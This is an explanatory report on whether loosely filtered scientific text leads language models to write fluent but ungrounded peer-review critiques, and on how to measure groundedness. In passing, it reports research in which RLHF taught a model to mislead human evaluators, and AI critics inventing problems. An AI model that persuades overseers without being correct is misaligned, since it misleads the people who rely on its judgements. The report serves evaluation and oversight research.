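# Does poorly filtered scientific text make language models write ungrounded expert-style critique?

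## What the claim says, and what would have to be true

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, one fragment at a time, how a text continues. It learns to do this from a very large collection of documents, which includes scientific papers and some peer reviews, the reports in which scientists judge each other's papers. Models can now write such reports too. In *CLAIMCHECK*, Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025) observe that a model can easily produce a plausible, if generic, review, but that tying the review soundly to the paper's claims remains hard. One suspected cause is that developers filter the scientific documents in the training text too little, so the model learns the style of expert criticism without the substance.

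### One paper, two criticisms

Imagine a paper that compares 240 pupils who were given a reading app for a term with 240 who went without it. The abstract states that the app improves reading for pupils of every ability. A table near the end splits the results by how well the pupils read at the start. For the weakest third, the estimated gain is 0.4 points on a 100-point test, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 2.9. Two reviewers send in one remark each.

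> The claim about pupils of every ability goes beyond the evidence. The table of results by starting level shows a gain of 0.4 points for the weakest third, with an interval that includes zero.

> Although the results are promising, the evaluation is not sufficiently robust, comparison with recent alternatives is limited, and the mechanism behind the reported effect remains underdeveloped.

Both remarks are critiques, meaning statements that something in a piece of technical work is wrong, unsupported or missing. They also have the vocabulary, form and confidence of expert criticism. Here, expert-style imitation means model-written text with these features, whether or not it is grounded. A critique is grounded if it points to something actually in the paper, or actually missing from it, and the paper supports the criticism. Only the remark about the weakest third is grounded. The remark about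 robustness could appear word for word in a review of a paper on battery chemistry. It may even be true of the reading app, since most papers have weaknesses somewhere, but the authors could not tell from it what to fix.

A critique can also be specific and false. Suppose a third reviewer complains that the authors never say how many pupils dropped out, when the methods section gives the number. *PremiseCheck* (2026), which sorts the reasons why experts judged review comments incorrect, calls this "neglect". Its other categories of factual error are misreading what the paper does, making a claim with no basis in the paper, and misstating its content. It puts errors of judgement, such as undue harshness or a mistaken view of the field, in a separate class. *ReviewScore* (2025) similarly labels a review point "misinformed" if it is a stated weakness that rests on a false premise about the paper,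 or a question the paper already answers.

Ou and colleagues use a narrower definition. They look for a target claim, which is a particular claim in the paper whose truth or accuracy the critique clearly disputes, and they exclude remarks about omissions. A definition that also admits correct remarks about omissions suits this question better, because an omission can be a real fault, as when a trial has no comparison group. Mentioning a figure is not enough under either definition. *TADDLE* (2026), a system for detecting deficient machine-written reviews, counts a criticism as unsubstantiated if it cites a figure or formula without supporting detail.

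Some ungrounded text is easy to spot. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports a review by a Llama model that ended in 64 consecutive short sentences of praise, any of which would suit almost any study. Ungrounded text is harder to spot when it reads well. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) points out that a report can be fluent, detailed and well organised and still miss the weakness that matters most scientifically.

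This matters wherever someone acts on a critique without redoing the work behind it, as conference chairs and journal editors routinely do. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that automate nearly every stage of peer review, from the first report to the final summary. Model-written critiques also have a role in supervising other models. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) proposed using them to help people judge work that is too difficult for them to judge alone, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), models found substantially more deliberately inserted programming errors than paid human reviewers did. But the models also raised trivial complaints and invented problems, and an overseer who trusts a fluent critique of an invented problem will correct the wrong thing.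 People working with a model made both kinds of mistake less often than the model alone.

### How a model is made, and where the filter sits

Text enters a model at several points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes data collection as the first stage, in which developers gather raw text from across the internet, clean it, remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. Next comes pretraining, in which the model adjusts its internal settings on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, producing a base model with a broad range of information.

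Developers then refine the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as papers paired with their reviews. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and developers reward the better ones. The reward can be based on people's preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or on checking whether the answer is correct, which works for mathematics and computer code. Critiques of papers seldom have a known correct answer to check against, so developers who want to reward good critiques need another way to identify them.

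A quality filter is the rule or trained classifier used to decide which documents enter the training corpus. It is mostly applied before pretraining, to far too many documents for people to read individually. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose pretraining mix holds almost six trillion tokens (words or parts of words), about 14 per cent of them from academic PDF files. The filtering steps it lists for those files concern language, spam, duplication, personal data and the share of tables and numbers, so a well-written paper with a false result would pass them all.

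Smaller collections allow closer screening. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a small model rejects only clearly defective papers before an extra round of pretraining, leaving about 1.8 million. A language model scores the papers meant for fine-tuning on technical soundness, evidence, clarity and style. A model's training text can therefore be poorly filtered at one stage and not at another.

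### Five defects under one name

The phrase also covers at least five kinds of defect, and there is no reason to expect the same effect from each.

Recognisable junk is text whose form shows that it is bad, such as scrambled words, pages of repeated keywords, or a document whose columns ran together in conversion. Filters are built to catch it. *TBDFiltering* (2026), for instance, instructs a language-model rater to mark text down for gibberish and incoherent sentences. A model trained on a lot of junk would probably write worse in general, but the complaint is about criticism that reads well.

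Expert-looking error is false or empty content in the form of good scientific writing. One example would be a fabricated trial of the reading app, with tidy tables about pupils who never existed. The rater in *TBDFiltering* bases 40 per cent of the score on language, 40 on knowledge value (with scientific articles among its examples of valuable text) and 20 on safety and reliability. The fabricated trial would lose marks only if the rater could detect a problem from the text alone. A retraction, a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper, helps only if whoever holds the copy in the corpus receives the notice.

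Machine-written text differs in origin, and much of it may be accurate. The worry is that models write reviews, the reviews become public, and later models train on them. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that models had substantially modified 6.5 to 16.9 per cent of the review text at leading AI conferences. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a reviewing model on official conference reviews and another on reviews that an earlier model had generated. They then had both versions review the same paper on video generation. The version trained on generated reviews repeated that the results were "not convincing enough" without explaining why. The other version named a rival method that the paper should have included in its comparisons, but it also complained about missing discussions of limitations and applications, which would fit many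 papers. The researchers chose this single pair of reviews as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the difference is.

Careless human reviews are the defect closest to the behaviour in question, because the text is itself criticism. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) examined reviews of 3,900 papers from two large machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. Where authors disputed a reviewer's point, the researchers used the meta-review, a senior reviewer's summary of the discussion, to decide who was right. By that test, 36.76 per cent of reviews contained at least one incorrect point, and most of the disputes came from misunderstandings or overlooked details. Deng and colleagues concede that the meta-review is an imperfect way to settle disputes, and language models did the matching. For *ReviewScore*, human experts checked ICLR reviews point by point and judged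 15.2 per cent of weaknesses and 26.4 per cent of questions to be misinformed.

Text that was sound when written can also lose the material it refers to. The pipeline in *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* leaves out appendices, so a sentence that refers to a proof there may remain without the proof. References and figures can also be lost. For a review, the missing material may be the draft that the reviewer read. Ou and colleagues restricted their data to rejected NeurIPS submissions for this reason, since only the final version of an accepted paper is public. Suppose a reviewer asked the app's authors for results by starting level, and the authors added a table of them. Pairing that review with the published paper creates an example of ungrounded critique, in which an expert complains that a table is missing when it is there,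 even though neither the reviewer nor the authors did anything wrong.

### The claim as a chain

The claim is that defective scientific text passes the filter, the model learns from it, and the model's critiques become less grounded while staying fluent. A direct test would compare two models that differ only in how strictly their scientific training text was filtered, by having both review the same papers. If the claim is right, the model trained on loosely filtered text will produce a smaller share of grounded critiques, but readers who haven't seen the papers will find its critiques just as expert. Nobody appears to have published this experiment, so each step of the claim has to be examined separately.

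The first link holds only if enough defective text gets through to matter, and if it is the right kind of text. A fabricated trial may leave a model with a false belief about reading apps. The model could then write a critique that quotes the paper accurately but is wrong about the field, which the scheme in *PremiseCheck* counts as an error of judgement. Careless reviews, and reviews paired with the wrong version of a paper, could lead to ungrounded critique more directly because they are examples of criticism that doesn't fit its paper.

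Published work comes closest to asserting the middle link. Deng and colleagues write that systems trained on human reviews as ground truth inherit the subjectivity and occasional errors of those reviews. This statement concerns fine-tuning, and they offer it as a motive for their benchmark. They found that machine reviewers make errors, but those errors could be inherited from human reviews or have many other causes.

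*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) describes models trained on the answers of ChatGPT, a stronger system. They picked up its fluent, confident style but remained weak on facts, because they couldn't reproduce the substance of the answers. A model can therefore learn style without content even from good examples, so ungrounded critique in an expert tone doesn't by itself show that poor filtering caused it.

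For the final step to hold, the habit must persist through later training and make the model's critiques less grounded without making them less fluent. If fluency declined too, poor data might still be the cause, but the critiques would be badly written and wouldn't sound like an expert's.

### Other explanations for the same behaviour

Many researchers would first explain ungrounded critique by a lack of ability. To write the remark about the weakest third of pupils, a model has to find the table, read the interval and connect it with a sentence in the abstract. A model that can't do this reliably still has to write something, and it can always fall back on stock complaints. Li and Xiao (2025), in *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, found that five models consistently underperformed at identifying weaknesses and at adjusting their feedback to the quality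 of the paper. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in explicit steps before answering, seem to do better. Deng and colleagues find that they substantiate their reviews more fully, and *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports impressive performance by the leading ones at finding critical errors. If ability is the explanation, ungrounded critique should become less common as models improve, even if nobody changes the filter. This explanation overlaps with the one based on filtering, because better training text also makes models more able.

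Others attribute the problem to the rewards used in later training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback raised people's approval of a model's answers without necessarily making the answers more correct, and that evaluators accepted wrong answers more often afterwards. When the researchers trained against a different reward, the model misled people far less often, and they concluded that flaws in the original reward had caused the problem. The study did not cover reviews of papers, but if the same mechanism applies to them, a model trained on perfectly filtered text could still write critiques that persuade without being correct, because it was rewarded for persuading people.

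The remaining explanation is that the fault lies in what the model is given when it writes. Some prompts practically dictate generic remarks. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) includes a set of instructions, designed to imitate human reviewers, that tells the model to check whether the method lacks theoretical justification and whether the paper overlooks prior work, and says that reviewers often complain about both. Wu and colleagues note that a model may also fall back on generic critiques when it has only the submitted paper and not the surrounding literature. *ScholarPeer* (2026), a system that consults outside sources, named specific earlier work that a paper had omitted where a competing reviewer found none, although that comparison rests on a language model's summary of another model's verdicts.

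Prompting is the easiest of these causes to test, since it requires no new training. Yang and colleagues had a model review a sample of 600 papers, first with a standard prompt and then with an expert prompt that stressed the importance of the problem and the fit between claims, methods and evidence. The expert prompt narrowed some of the gaps between machine and human critiques, but mostly it strengthened habits the model already had, such as arguing formally and linking many elements. The study measured the kinds of criticism in the reviews, so it doesn't show whether the formally argued critiques were right about their papers.

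## How to measure whether a critique is grounded

The final part of the claim is that poor training text makes a model's critiques less grounded but leaves them fluent. Testing this requires a measure that good prose alone can't raise. Many existing scores combine several judgements into one number, so it helps to separate them first.

### Four questions about one remark

We can check a critique with four questions. Does it name a target, such as a claim, a table or a missing analysis? Does that target exist? Is the objection true of it? Does the fault matter to the paper's conclusions? A grounded critique has a real target and a true objection. Whether the fault matters is a separate question, because an accurate remark can be trivial. Here are five remarks on the imaginary paper about the reading app, with a dash where a question doesn't arise.

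| Remark | Names a target? | Target exists? | Objection true? | Would it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluation is not sufficiently robust. | No | – | – | – |
| The results by age group contradict the abstract. (The paper has no results by age group.) | Yes | No | – | – |
| The methods section omits the number of pupils who dropped out. (It gives the number.) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The table by starting level rounds to one decimal place and the text to two. (It does.) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
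| The abstract claims a benefit for every ability, but the gain for the weakest third could be zero. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a critique says that a trial doesn't report how many participants dropped out, a judge who doesn't read the methods section will probably rate the remark highly, because the omission would be a serious fault. *PaperCritic* (2026), which trains AI reviewers, uses one model to score how closely a remark connects to a claim and how severe the fault would be, each from 0 to 3. That model is told to assume that the remark's facts are right, and a separate model judges whether they are.

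A comment can also address a specific passage without naming it. *ReGround* (2026) collects reviewers' comments that refer to a paper only implicitly, and uses the authors' replies to find the passage each comment is about. This method depends on how authors understood the comments and which ones they chose to answer, so it may miss many weakly grounded comments. Still, the collected comments show that counting explicit references to sections and tables will miss some good critiques.

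Published measures omit a critique's correctness more often than any other property. *ReviewScore* lists several methods that test whether a review comment has support in the paper or can be linked to one of its claims, but do not explicitly test whether the comment is correct.

### Linking critiques to claims

Ou and colleagues' dataset, CLAIMCHECK, links critiques in peer reviews to the claims they dispute. The researchers started with 1,575 public reviews of 378 rejected NeurIPS papers, kept reviews containing certain words associated with claims, and then narrowed the set to papers on natural language processing (NLP), the field most of them work in. That left 60 reviews of 41 papers. They marked 168 weaknesses in the reviews that seemed to dispute a claim, and tied 120 of them to at least one particular claim. The other 48 aren't necessarily wrong, since a reviewer may object to something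 a paper implies but never states. Because the researchers selected reviews that talk about claims, 120 out of 168 is not an estimate of how often reviewers in general have a definite target.

The dataset supports three tasks. In claim association, a model receives a weakness that a reviewer found and has to pick out the claims the reviewer is disputing. In weakness labelling and editing, the model classifies the weakness (insufficient evidence, contradictory evidence, lack of novelty and so on) and rewrites it to be more specific if needed. Claim verification is closest to what a reviewer does, because the model receives only a claim and the paper and has to find a weakness itself.

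Ou and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini from OpenAI and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the results show what models could do around the start of 2025. In claim association, every model agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other. The table gives results for the other tasks. Its label columns show agreement with the experts on whether the fault was insufficient evidence, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

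| Model | Label, given the reviewer's remark | Label, given only the claim | Judges prefer the model's edit (%) | Model's own remark matches the reviewer's (%) | Model's own remark differs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 4.6 | 12.5 | 6.8 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.9 | 23.4 | 15.0 | 4.8 | 85.9 |
| o3-mini | 67.2 | −6.6 | 30.0 | 9.3 | 80.5 |
| o1 | 70.6 | 8.7 | 22.5 | 8.7 | 83.0 |

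The models could identify the kind of fault a human critique raised when they were shown the critique, but they mostly raised a different kind from the reviewer's when they had to find a fault themselves. Editing helped little, as two human judges compared the versions of 20 remarks per model and most often called a tie for every model. Some edits made remarks more polite and removed line numbers or quotation marks, which would have made the disputed passage harder for the authors to find.

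The last two columns need more caution because GPT-4o decided whether two remarks matched, after condensing each reviewer's remark to the part about the claim in question. A remark that differs from the reviewer's can also be right, since one reviewer rarely finds everything. Ou and colleagues therefore read model remarks themselves. They report, without giving counts, that many were too generic and a few denied that the paper had commented on the claim at all.

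### How far experts agree

Scores like these compare a model with an expert, so they depend on how well experts agree with each other. Suppose one expert decides that a weakness disputes claims 3 and 7, and another picks claims 7, 12 and 15. A common measure of overlap, F1, is twice the number of shared picks divided by the total number of picks, here 2 × 1 ÷ 5, or 40 on a scale of 100. In Ou and colleagues' pilot, five experts working on five pairs of papers and reviews averaged an F1 of 28.5. Giving partial credit for similar wording raised the average to 45.8.

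The experts agreed well on whether a weakness concerned novelty, with a Krippendorff's alpha (the measure in the label columns above) of 77.6. Alpha was 44.6 for insufficient evidence and zero for clarity. The experts also rated each weakness for validity, meaning how well founded it was, and for subjectivity. The paper's table gives an alpha of 13.1 for validity and 18.2 for subjectivity, but its text reverses the two numbers. Either way, the experts agreed only slightly more than chance on whether a critique was valid.

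Only one expert annotated each example in the main part of CLAIMCHECK. If the pilot is a fair guide, a second expert who took the test would score about 28.5 on exact matches, so a model with that score would be doing as well as an expert. That score is an estimated practical ceiling, but it is based on only five pairs, so the true ceiling could be well above or below it.

The same limit applies to judgements of whether a critique is valid. If a model's critiques are all correct but an expert misjudges 15 per cent of them, the model's measured score will be 85 per cent. If three such experts vote and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be wrong about 6 per cent of the time, and the score will rise to about 94 per cent. Several experts per critique are therefore worth using, although experts from the same field probably share some mistakes.

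Careful procedures also seem to help annotators agree. For *ReviewScore*, groups of three graduate students judged each review point independently. They then rechecked the points where they had disagreed widely, without seeing each other's answers, and changed only clear mistakes. Median alpha across the groups was 48.9 on the same scale, and the best group reached 66.3. Those figures come from a different task, and rechecking tends to raise agreement, so we can't attribute the whole difference from CLAIMCHECK to better method. The work took 15 students 244 hours for 40 papers.

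### What experts mark as deficient

In *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked experts to judge whole reviews sentence by sentence. Their dataset, ReviewCritique, contains 380 human reviews of 100 papers, plus 60 reviews that GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude Opus wrote for 20 of those papers. Forty researchers with reviewing experience marked a sentence as deficient if it contained a factual error or misreading, lacked constructive feedback, was overly subjective or offensive, or claimed a fault without evidence. Two people worked on each paper separately, and a senior expert settled their disagreements.

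The experts marked 6.27 per cent of sentences in human reviews as deficient, and 13.97 per cent in model reviews. They also sorted the deficient sentences by type of error. Du and colleagues report each type as a share of the deficient sentences, which makes misunderstanding look much more typical of humans (22.86 per cent) than of models (9.87 per cent). But models had more than twice the rate of deficient sentences to begin with. Multiplying the figures gives each type as a share of all sentences:

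| Type of error | Human reviews (% of all sentences) | Model reviews (% of all sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the paper | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Neglecting what the paper states | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Inexpert statement | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Request outside the paper's scope | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| Superficial remark | 0.2 | 1.3 |

Per sentence, models misunderstood papers about as often as humans did. Requests outside the paper's scope and superficial remarks account for about two thirds of the gap between models and humans. Typical examples were requests for more experiments or for tests in languages other than English, which would apply to most papers in the field. These are close to the ungrounded critique this report is about, but the experts found only 225 deficient sentences in the model reviews, so the figures for the rarer types are based on a few dozen sentences at most.

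Models also wrote a higher share of deficient sentences in reviews of accepted papers (17.73 per cent) than of rejected ones (10.14 per cent), while humans showed the opposite pattern. Du and colleagues suggest that the models made the same superficial criticisms whatever the quality of the paper, and that such criticisms are more often wrong about a good one. The overall ratings fit this explanation, since models gave accepted and rejected papers nearly the same average score (7.43 and 7.47 out of 10), while human reviewers gave them 6.41 and 4.81. There were only ten papers in each group, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

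The rate of deficient sentences has a weakness as a measure of grounding, because it covers summaries and praise as well as criticism. In the models' sections on strengths, 53.2 per cent of sentences only rephrased the submission. Such sentences are unlikely to be deficient, so they lower the overall rate without improving the criticism.

### Precision and recall

Counting only the critical points avoids that problem:

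> precision = valid points with a real target ÷ all critical points

> recall = known errors that the critic found ÷ all known errors

Suppose experts agree that the paper on the reading app has five errors, and a model makes eight critical points about it. Six have a target that exists, and four of those six are correct, so precision is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. Three of the four correct points concern errors on the experts' list, so recall is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. The fourth concerns a real error the experts missed, so it raises precision but not recall.

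Precision and recall are each misleading without the other. A model that makes one safe, correct point about one of five listed errors has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.2. *Can We Automate Scientific Reviewing?* (2021) used an early measure similar to precision, the share of a review's negative comments that came with evidence. It gave the maximum value of 1 to any review with no negative comments, even one made up entirely of praise.

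Measuring recall requires a list of known errors, which researchers can get by planting errors in a paper or verifying existing ones. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found that two openly available models detected 12.1 per cent of verified errors, and 22.2 per cent when given a one-sentence instruction to verify. Recall measures only the share of listed errors that a review catches, so a critic can raise it by making many objections, even if most are wrong.

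### The swap test

Precision and recall both need expert labour. The swap test is a cheaper check for the stock complaint that fits any paper. It asks how much more probable the critique is after its own paper than after a different one:

> S = log p(critique, given its own paper) − log p(critique, given another paper)

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to the words of the critique given the paper. With invented numbers, the remark about the weakest third of pupils might have a log-probability of −60 given its own paper and −95 given a paper on another reading programme, so S is 35. The remark about insufficient robustness might have −70 and −71, so S is 1, and the remark is only about 2.7 times as probable given its own paper as given the other. Dividing S by the number of words in the critique makes critiques of different lengths comparable. The other paper should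 come from the same field, because the word "pupils" alone would produce a high score if the other paper were about battery chemistry.

A critique with a high S is specific but can still be false. The complaint about missing dropout figures would probably score well because it concerns pupils in a trial, even though the paper gives the figures. The test can also give too low a score to a true remark that applies to many papers, such as a complaint that a table has no confidence intervals.

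The formula is an illustration, and published swap tests compare texts instead of probabilities. *Reviewer2* (2024) measures how similar a generated review is to human reviews of the same paper and to human reviews of other papers, and uses the drop between the two as a measure of specificity. In its experiments, specificity fell with further training in versions that weren't prompted with which aspects to cover, and rose in versions that were. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) similarly pairs the model's feedback on one paper with human feedback on another from the same journal and subject category, or from the same year of a conference. If the model mostly writes generic feedback, the overlap with human comments should hardly drop. *MMReview* (2025) also mentions an estimator based on mutual information, which is closely related to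 S, but researchers have used it to compare machine reviews with human ones.

Du and colleagues measure repetition without swapping anything. For each sentence in a review they multiply two logarithms:

> log(sentences in the review ÷ similar sentences in it) × log(number of reviews ÷ reviews containing a similar sentence)

They then average over sentences and reviews. A sentence that appears in all 20 reviews scores zero, because log(20 ÷ 20) is zero. One that appears once, in a single review of 25 sentences, scores about 9.6. Human reviews averaged 6.04, Claude Opus 4.09, Gemini 1.5 3.82 and GPT-4 3.34. Part of this gap may be unrelated to grounding, because each model wrote all the reviews in its set, while many different people wrote the human ones. One person who reviewed 20 papers would also repeat favourite phrases.

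### Similarity to human reviews

Many researchers have avoided expert labour by comparing machine reviews with human reviews of the same paper. According to *MMReview*, most earlier work did this with automatic measures of shared words or similar meaning. A machine review scores higher on these measures if it sounds like a reviewer, and lower if it makes a correct point that the human reviewers missed. It can also score higher by repeating a reviewer's mistake, a real risk given the share of misinformed points that experts found for *ReviewScore*.

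Even good reviewers would do poorly on this test, because their reviews differ so much from one another. Du and colleagues used BERTScore to measure how similar in meaning reviews of the same paper were. The average similarity was 59.15 between human reviews and between 70 and 72 for reviews by different models.

Matching individual comments is an improvement, but vague comments match easily. *MARG* (2024), which describes a system in which several models write a review together, gives an example in which a machine comment asking for a "more thorough comparison" with other methods matched a human comment that the proposed method did worse than others in some cases. The human had found a result that hurts the paper, while the machine comment would fit almost any paper. When the researchers required closer matches or equally specific comments, recall dropped sharply for a competing system that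 wrote many vague comments, but relatively little for MARG's own version. The strictness of the matching rule can therefore determine which system looks better at finding faults.

Rules that reward specific detail have the opposite problem. *ActReview* (2026) uses a quick specificity score, which adds the number of references to places in the paper, half the number of distinct terms in capitals, and 0.3 times the number of numerical expressions. The invented remark "Table 9 and Section 7 show that the ANOVA failed in 35% of schools" scores at least 2.8, even if the paper has no Table 9, Section 7 or ANOVA (a statistical test). The sound remark about the weakest third of pupils, as worded in the table of remarks above, scores zero because it has no section reference, acronym or number.

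### Models as judges

The newer practice is to have a language model grade the reviews. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges respond to substance or to presentation. It compared 674 human reviews with 4,044 machine rewrites that kept the judgements and arguments and changed only the wording and style. People who checked 50 of the pairs judged the two versions equivalent as feedback to an author in 94 per cent of their annotations. A score meant to measure content should therefore be almost the same for both versions.

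Of 29 such metrics from four earlier projects, 23 changed significantly. Only six passed a robustness test, which required evidence that the average change was smaller than a fifth of the standard deviation of the changes. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-5-mini as the judge, 24 metrics kept the same classification.

Rewriting raised one overall score by about 5.6 points out of 100 but lowered the ScholarPeer metrics, which grade a review against a human one. Their score for analytical depth fell by 1.19 on a ten-point scale, and even the score for technical accuracy fell by 0.42. Amirshahi and colleagues think this happened because rewriting made the reviews look less like the human reference. If so, metrics that compare a review with a human one are still sensitive to style, but they favor a different style.

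The number of failures depends partly on the chosen threshold, and many rewrites come from the same original review, so the individual significance tests deserve some caution. A more important limitation is that the study changed the reviews' style but kept their content, so it can't show whether the judges would notice a critique made false in the same style. The six robust metrics mostly measure concrete things, such as the number of actionable points in a review, and a false point can still be actionable.

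Consistent scores don't show that a judge is measuring groundedness either. *TreeReview* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade each review three times and reported a reliability of 0.96 for the averaged scores, where 1 is perfect, but a judge that just gave longer reviews higher scores would be equally consistent.

Two models trained on differently filtered text may well differ in how polished their writing is. If polish affects a judge's scores, those scores could show a difference in grounding where there is none, or hide one that exists.

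### Checking automatic grounding scores against experts

In *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive* (Sadallah, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2025), three annotators rated the grounding of 1,430 review comments from 1 to 5, based on how clearly each comment pointed to a part of the paper and said what needed improvement. Their agreement on grounding was 0.435, the lowest of the four qualities studied, on a weighted kappa scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and large disagreements count more heavily. Annotators disagreed mainly about implicit references, such as a complaint that the authors had tested a method on only two datasets.

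The researchers trained a small model on about 9,000 machine-labelled comments. Its average kappa with the individual annotators was 0.526, higher than the annotators' agreement with each other. This can happen because a model can learn the typical rating without picking up each person's quirks. Agreement between people is therefore only a practical ceiling, which a model can exceed.

But the annotators and the model saw only the comment, not the paper, so their ratings measure whether a comment seems to refer to a specific part of the paper. They couldn't check whether that part exists or whether the objection is true. The invented remark about Table 9 would probably score well. Sadallah and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the full paper for 100 comments, and its ratings then moved further from the human ones on three of the four qualities, including grounding. Because the human ratings were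 based on the comment alone, we can learn little from this about whether the paper helps a judge establish the truth.

Other researchers have since adopted the scorer. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) applies it to reviews from different conferences and years. *ProReviewer* (2026) averages its scores with those of two general-purpose models to grade machine reviews, and adds a human evaluation. The human evaluation is useful because the scorer's results can differ from a person's. When Sadallah and colleagues compared human reviews with GPT-4's on 20 papers, their scorer rated the human comments significantly higher on grounding (2.92 against 2.43). One of the researchers rated the same comments by hand and found a smaller difference (3.28 against 2.91), which could have been chance.

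*ReviewScore* comes closer to testing whether a criticism is true, because its judges read the paper under review. It breaks a criticism into premises, including unstated ones. The complaint about dropouts in the reading-app trial has at least two premises, that the paper doesn't report how many pupils left and that uneven losses could distort the comparison. The criticism fails because the first premise is false, even though the second is true. To find the premises, a language model proposes a list and translates it into formal logic. A program then checks that the conclusion follows, and the language model checks that the list is faithful to the original remark. Human experts judged 1,748 premises produced this way, using the paper, the works it cites or their own knowledge.

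Eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then tried to identify the misinformed points. Their F1 against the experts was roughly 0.4 to 0.5, and their kappa was mostly 0.3 to 0.4. Working premise by premise helped considerably. For example, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 on criticisms with supporting reasons from 0.137 to 0.466. The models did worst on assertions without supporting reasons, which is the form that stock complaints in an expert tone usually take. Two models scored zero on these.

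Claude Sonnet 4's overall F1 rose from 0.448 to 0.498 when it could also read the authors' reply, but its F1 on bare assertions fell. The judges had no access to figures or appendices, and the researchers left out reasoning models, so current systems may do better. Earlier models were much worse at a similar task. When Du and colleagues asked models to find the sentences that experts had marked as deficient, the best model's F1 was about 0.22, and experts had marked only about one in six of the sentences it flagged. An experiment on filtering would still need experts who have read the papers to check at least a sample of the critiques.

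## What theory predicts when bad text enters the training data

Pretraining minimises the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives to a training text x, so it favours a model that gives high probability to text people wrote. With unlimited data, this average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. So if the corpus includes reviews by both careful and careless reviewers, the best predictor raises a complaint about a paper as often as the two groups together raised it about papers the model cannot distinguish from it.

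### A mixture of careful and careless reviewers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 per cent of papers lack an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. Careful reviewers always complain when the ablation is missing and never otherwise. Careless reviewers make the same complaint half the time, whatever the paper contains. Each paper gets one review, and 40 per cent of reviews are careless.

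Careful reviewers then make true complaints in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18 per cent of all reviews. Careless reviewers add true complaints in 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 6 per cent and false complaints in 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 14 per cent. The complaint appears in 38 per cent of reviews in total, and is false in 37 per cent of those (0.14 ÷ 0.38). A model that matches the data will also be wrong 37 per cent of the time when it makes the complaint. If a filter cuts the careless share to 10 per cent, the complaint appears in 32 per cent of reviews and is false in 11 per cent of those (0.035 ÷ 0.32).

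These figures assume that the model correctly detects whether a paper has an ablation. A model that can't detect this will produce the complaint at the same rate for every paper, and 70 per cent of its complaints will be false because 70 per cent of papers have the ablation. The filter makes this model's complaints slightly less frequent but no more accurate. Most real models probably fall between these two cases, so the table includes one that classifies 80 per cent of papers correctly.

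| Model | False share of complaints, 40% careless reviews | False share of complaints, 10% careless reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Always sees whether the ablation is there | 37% | 11% |
| Sees it correctly in 80% of papers | 59% | 51% |
| Cannot tell | 70% | 70% |
| Always sees it, and can be asked for a careful review | 0% | 0% |

The same filter lowers the false share by 26 percentage points for the model that reads perfectly and by about 8 for the one that reads fairly well, so the model's ability limits how much filtering can help.

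The last row describes a model trained on reviews labelled as careful or careless, perhaps by an editor's rating. It can learn separate complaint frequencies for the two groups, and a user can ask for careful reviews. Labels can therefore replace filtering, but they can't correct a model that is unable to detect whether a paper includes the ablation. That model would imitate careful reviewers by complaining about 30 per cent of papers, and 70 per cent of those complaints would still be false.

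The illustration also assumes a filter that can recognise careless reviews. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, work out when a filter improves a model's answer. They treat a large, well-trained model as taking a vote among its training examples, in which examples similar to the current case count for more. Let q be the right answer's share of the vote before filtering. Let R be the rate at which the filter keeps wrong answers, divided by the rate at which it keeps right ones. It follows from their result that the right answer's share after filtering is:

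> q ÷ (q + (1 − q) × R)

The filter helps only if R is below 1. When a paper includes its ablation, the right answer is not to complain that one is missing, and q is 0.8 when 40 per cent of reviews are careless. A filter that keeps every careful review and one in six careless reviews has an R of about 0.21, which raises q to 0.95. A filter that scores only spelling and fluency has an R of 1 if careful and careless reviewers write equally well, so it leaves q unchanged. If the careless reviews are more polished, R exceeds 1 and the filter does harm. Mohri and colleagues add that a very strict filter can also do harm by removing nearly all the relevant examples of right answers.

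### Recognisable junk and expert-looking error

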